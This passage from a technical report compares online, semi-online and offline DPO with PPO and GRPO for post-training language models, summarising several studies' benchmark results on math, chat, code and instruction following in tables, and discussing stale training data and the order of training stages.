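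On mathematics, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped sharply under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO appeared to avoid the drop only because its entropy was measured on stored responses, which the trained policy had not written. The experiments did not find a way to prevent this loss of variety, and a reward for entropy was hard to tune. The drop was smaller in chat, perhaps because a reward model still gives different scores to responses that a checker would mark as equally correct.

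An extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response had helped in earlier work on iterative DPO, but it made no difference here, where chosen responses were not losing much probability. GroupDPO, which applies the DPO loss to every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the group, did no better than using one random pair. Neither did a weighted sum of the GroupDPO and GRPO losses.

### GRPO's larger lead over DPO on older pairs

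Other recent results clearly favour explicit-reward methods. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason at length before answering ordinary requests, and a reward model scored only the final answer. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 prompts. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge.

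| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

All four models were first trained to imitate examples of such reasoning, and the "Before" column gives their scores after this training. On average, GRPO beat DPO by 5.1 points and PPO by 1.5. On the three chat benchmarks alone, it beat DPO by about 12 points.

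In this report's terms, Bhaskar and colleagues ran offline DPO on the model's own responses, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their offline runs. The model wrote all eight responses to each prompt before DPO began and generated no new ones during training. Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO on-policy because the responses came from the model being trained.

The two studies can be compared on AlpacaEval, since both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on similar user requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. Bhaskar and colleagues reported scores of 45.1 for DPO and 58.7 for GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues reported 39.4 for offline DPO, 59.1 for GRPO and 62.8 for online DPO. Training on old responses can therefore, on its own, produce a gap at least as large as the one Bhaskar and colleagues found. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that old responses explain their gap, because the two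 studies differed in their reward models and their use of long reasoning.

Their runs on base models support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B, without any examples to imitate, scored 1.4 before training, 4.3 after DPO and 28.7 after GRPO. Such a model writes few good answers at the start, and offline DPO never trains on better ones. PPO reached 25.6 on this model but only 10.0 on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO scored 22.9. A single PPO run can evidently go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the method's general merits.

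Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters for three models with 3B to 4B parameters, using offline DPO, PPO and GRPO. No method changed a model's average score on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of ten, by more than 0.15 points, so the test couldn't separate the methods.

### Fresh pairs from several checks

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiments with fresh responses for both methods. The tasks had several checks per response, such as the tests for a program or the separate constraints in an instruction. Each method sampled eight new responses per prompt and made one update per batch, so DPO was fully online.

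GRPO needs a single number as the reward for each response, and the experiments tested two versions. The first is 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of checks passed. DPO instead learned from pairs in which one response passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose program A passes checks 1 and 2, program B passes only check 3, and program C passes only check 1. A is preferred to C, but B can't be compared with either. Such pairs can exist even when no program passes all its checks.

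The scores are the percentages of prompts on which the model met every requirement.

| Test | Model | GRPO, all checks | GRPO, share of checks | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | Qwen3-0.6B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| APPS, introductory | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| IFM5 (up to five constraints) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
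| MulDimIF (varied constraints) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| MathIF (mathematics with constraints) | Qwen3-0.6B | 22.6 | 30.7 | 31.9 |

GRPO does better on code and online DPO on instruction following, but most of the differences are small. DPO's scores on MBPP with the 0.6B model varied by more than two points between training runs, the APPS result comes from one run, and the 1.2-point lead on MathIF amounts to five of 420 problems. DPO's 3.9-point lead on IFM5 is more reliable, because it is an average over three runs and is much larger than the variation between them.

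These methods differ in their training signal as well as their loss. On MBPP, Yamashita and colleagues also ran GRPO with advantages based on the same kind of comparisons that DPO used. This version scored 40.5% and 66.2% with the two models, within a point of DPO. They did not report this control for IFM5, so DPO's lead there may come from the comparisons rather than its loss.

Online DPO at least raised the model's APPS score here, from 20.5% to 21.7%, whereas Xu and colleagues found that DPO on older pairs lowered it. The two studies used different models and scoring, but we would expect this difference in results if stale data caused much of the earlier failure.

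Yamashita and colleagues developed POLPO, which keeps DPO's implicit reward but fits all the comparisons in a group jointly. It beat both versions of GRPO on all six tests in the table, with 44.7% on MBPP for the smaller model and 25.9% on APPS. Researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, which may have favored POLPO, but the result is still evidence that a loss built on implicit rewards need not fall behind GRPO on tasks with checkable answers.

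### Missing comparisons

Only small experiments have compared PPO directly with fully online DPO, such as those by Noukhovitch and colleagues on a 410-million-parameter summarizer and by Shi and colleagues on GPT-2 Large models. Larger studies compared PPO with DPO trained on older responses. Experiments comparing fully online DPO with GRPO have used models of up to 8 billion parameters. No published comparison seems to test fully online DPO on long agent tasks.

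### What open model developers use

Developers of open models often use both kinds of method at different stages. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, Llama 3.1's post-training combined rejection sampling with repeated rounds of preference optimization on millions of examples. The Allen Institute for AI ran DPO before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in both Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). The developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-5.2 all used explicit-reward methods.

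These recipes mostly use preference pairs early on to shape general behaviour, then explicit rewards for reasoning and agent work. This is weak evidence about which loss is better, because a preference stage on stored pairs takes little compute, GRPO has the best software, and teams tend to keep what worked in their last model. Running DPO before GRPO also doesn't test how online DPO would perform in GRPO's place.

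The order of the training stages can matter more than the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO throughout and changed only the tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge for chat.

| Training tasks | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
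| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat after mathematics erased the model's gains in mathematics and left it worse at it than before. The reverse order kept most of the gains in both, which fits the common practice of putting tasks with checkable answers late. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in every batch also worked. The two-stage runs started from models that had already been trained once, so part of their lead in chat may come from longer training.

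### Results by study

The margins below are in percentage points or benchmark points, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Study | Task | Model | How online DPO was | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue | Llama 2 7B | Semi-online, in rounds | PPO, 36 wins to 28 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code (APPS) | Code Llama 34B | Pairs from the starting model and the dataset | PPO by 10.2 |
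| Tang and colleagues | Four preference tasks | T5, 770M | Online and offline, with the IPO loss | Online on all four, no PPO or GRPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Mathematics (Math500) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Online | Tie, DPO ahead by 0.6 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Online | DPO by 3.7 to 7.9 on three measures, GRPO by 3.9 on one |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Chat and general tasks | Llama 8B and Qwen 7B | Offline, on the model's own responses | GRPO over DPO by 5.1, PPO over DPO by 3.6 |
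| Yamashita and colleagues | Code (APPS) | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Online | GRPO by 1.9 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Instructions (IFM5) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Online | DPO by 3.9 |
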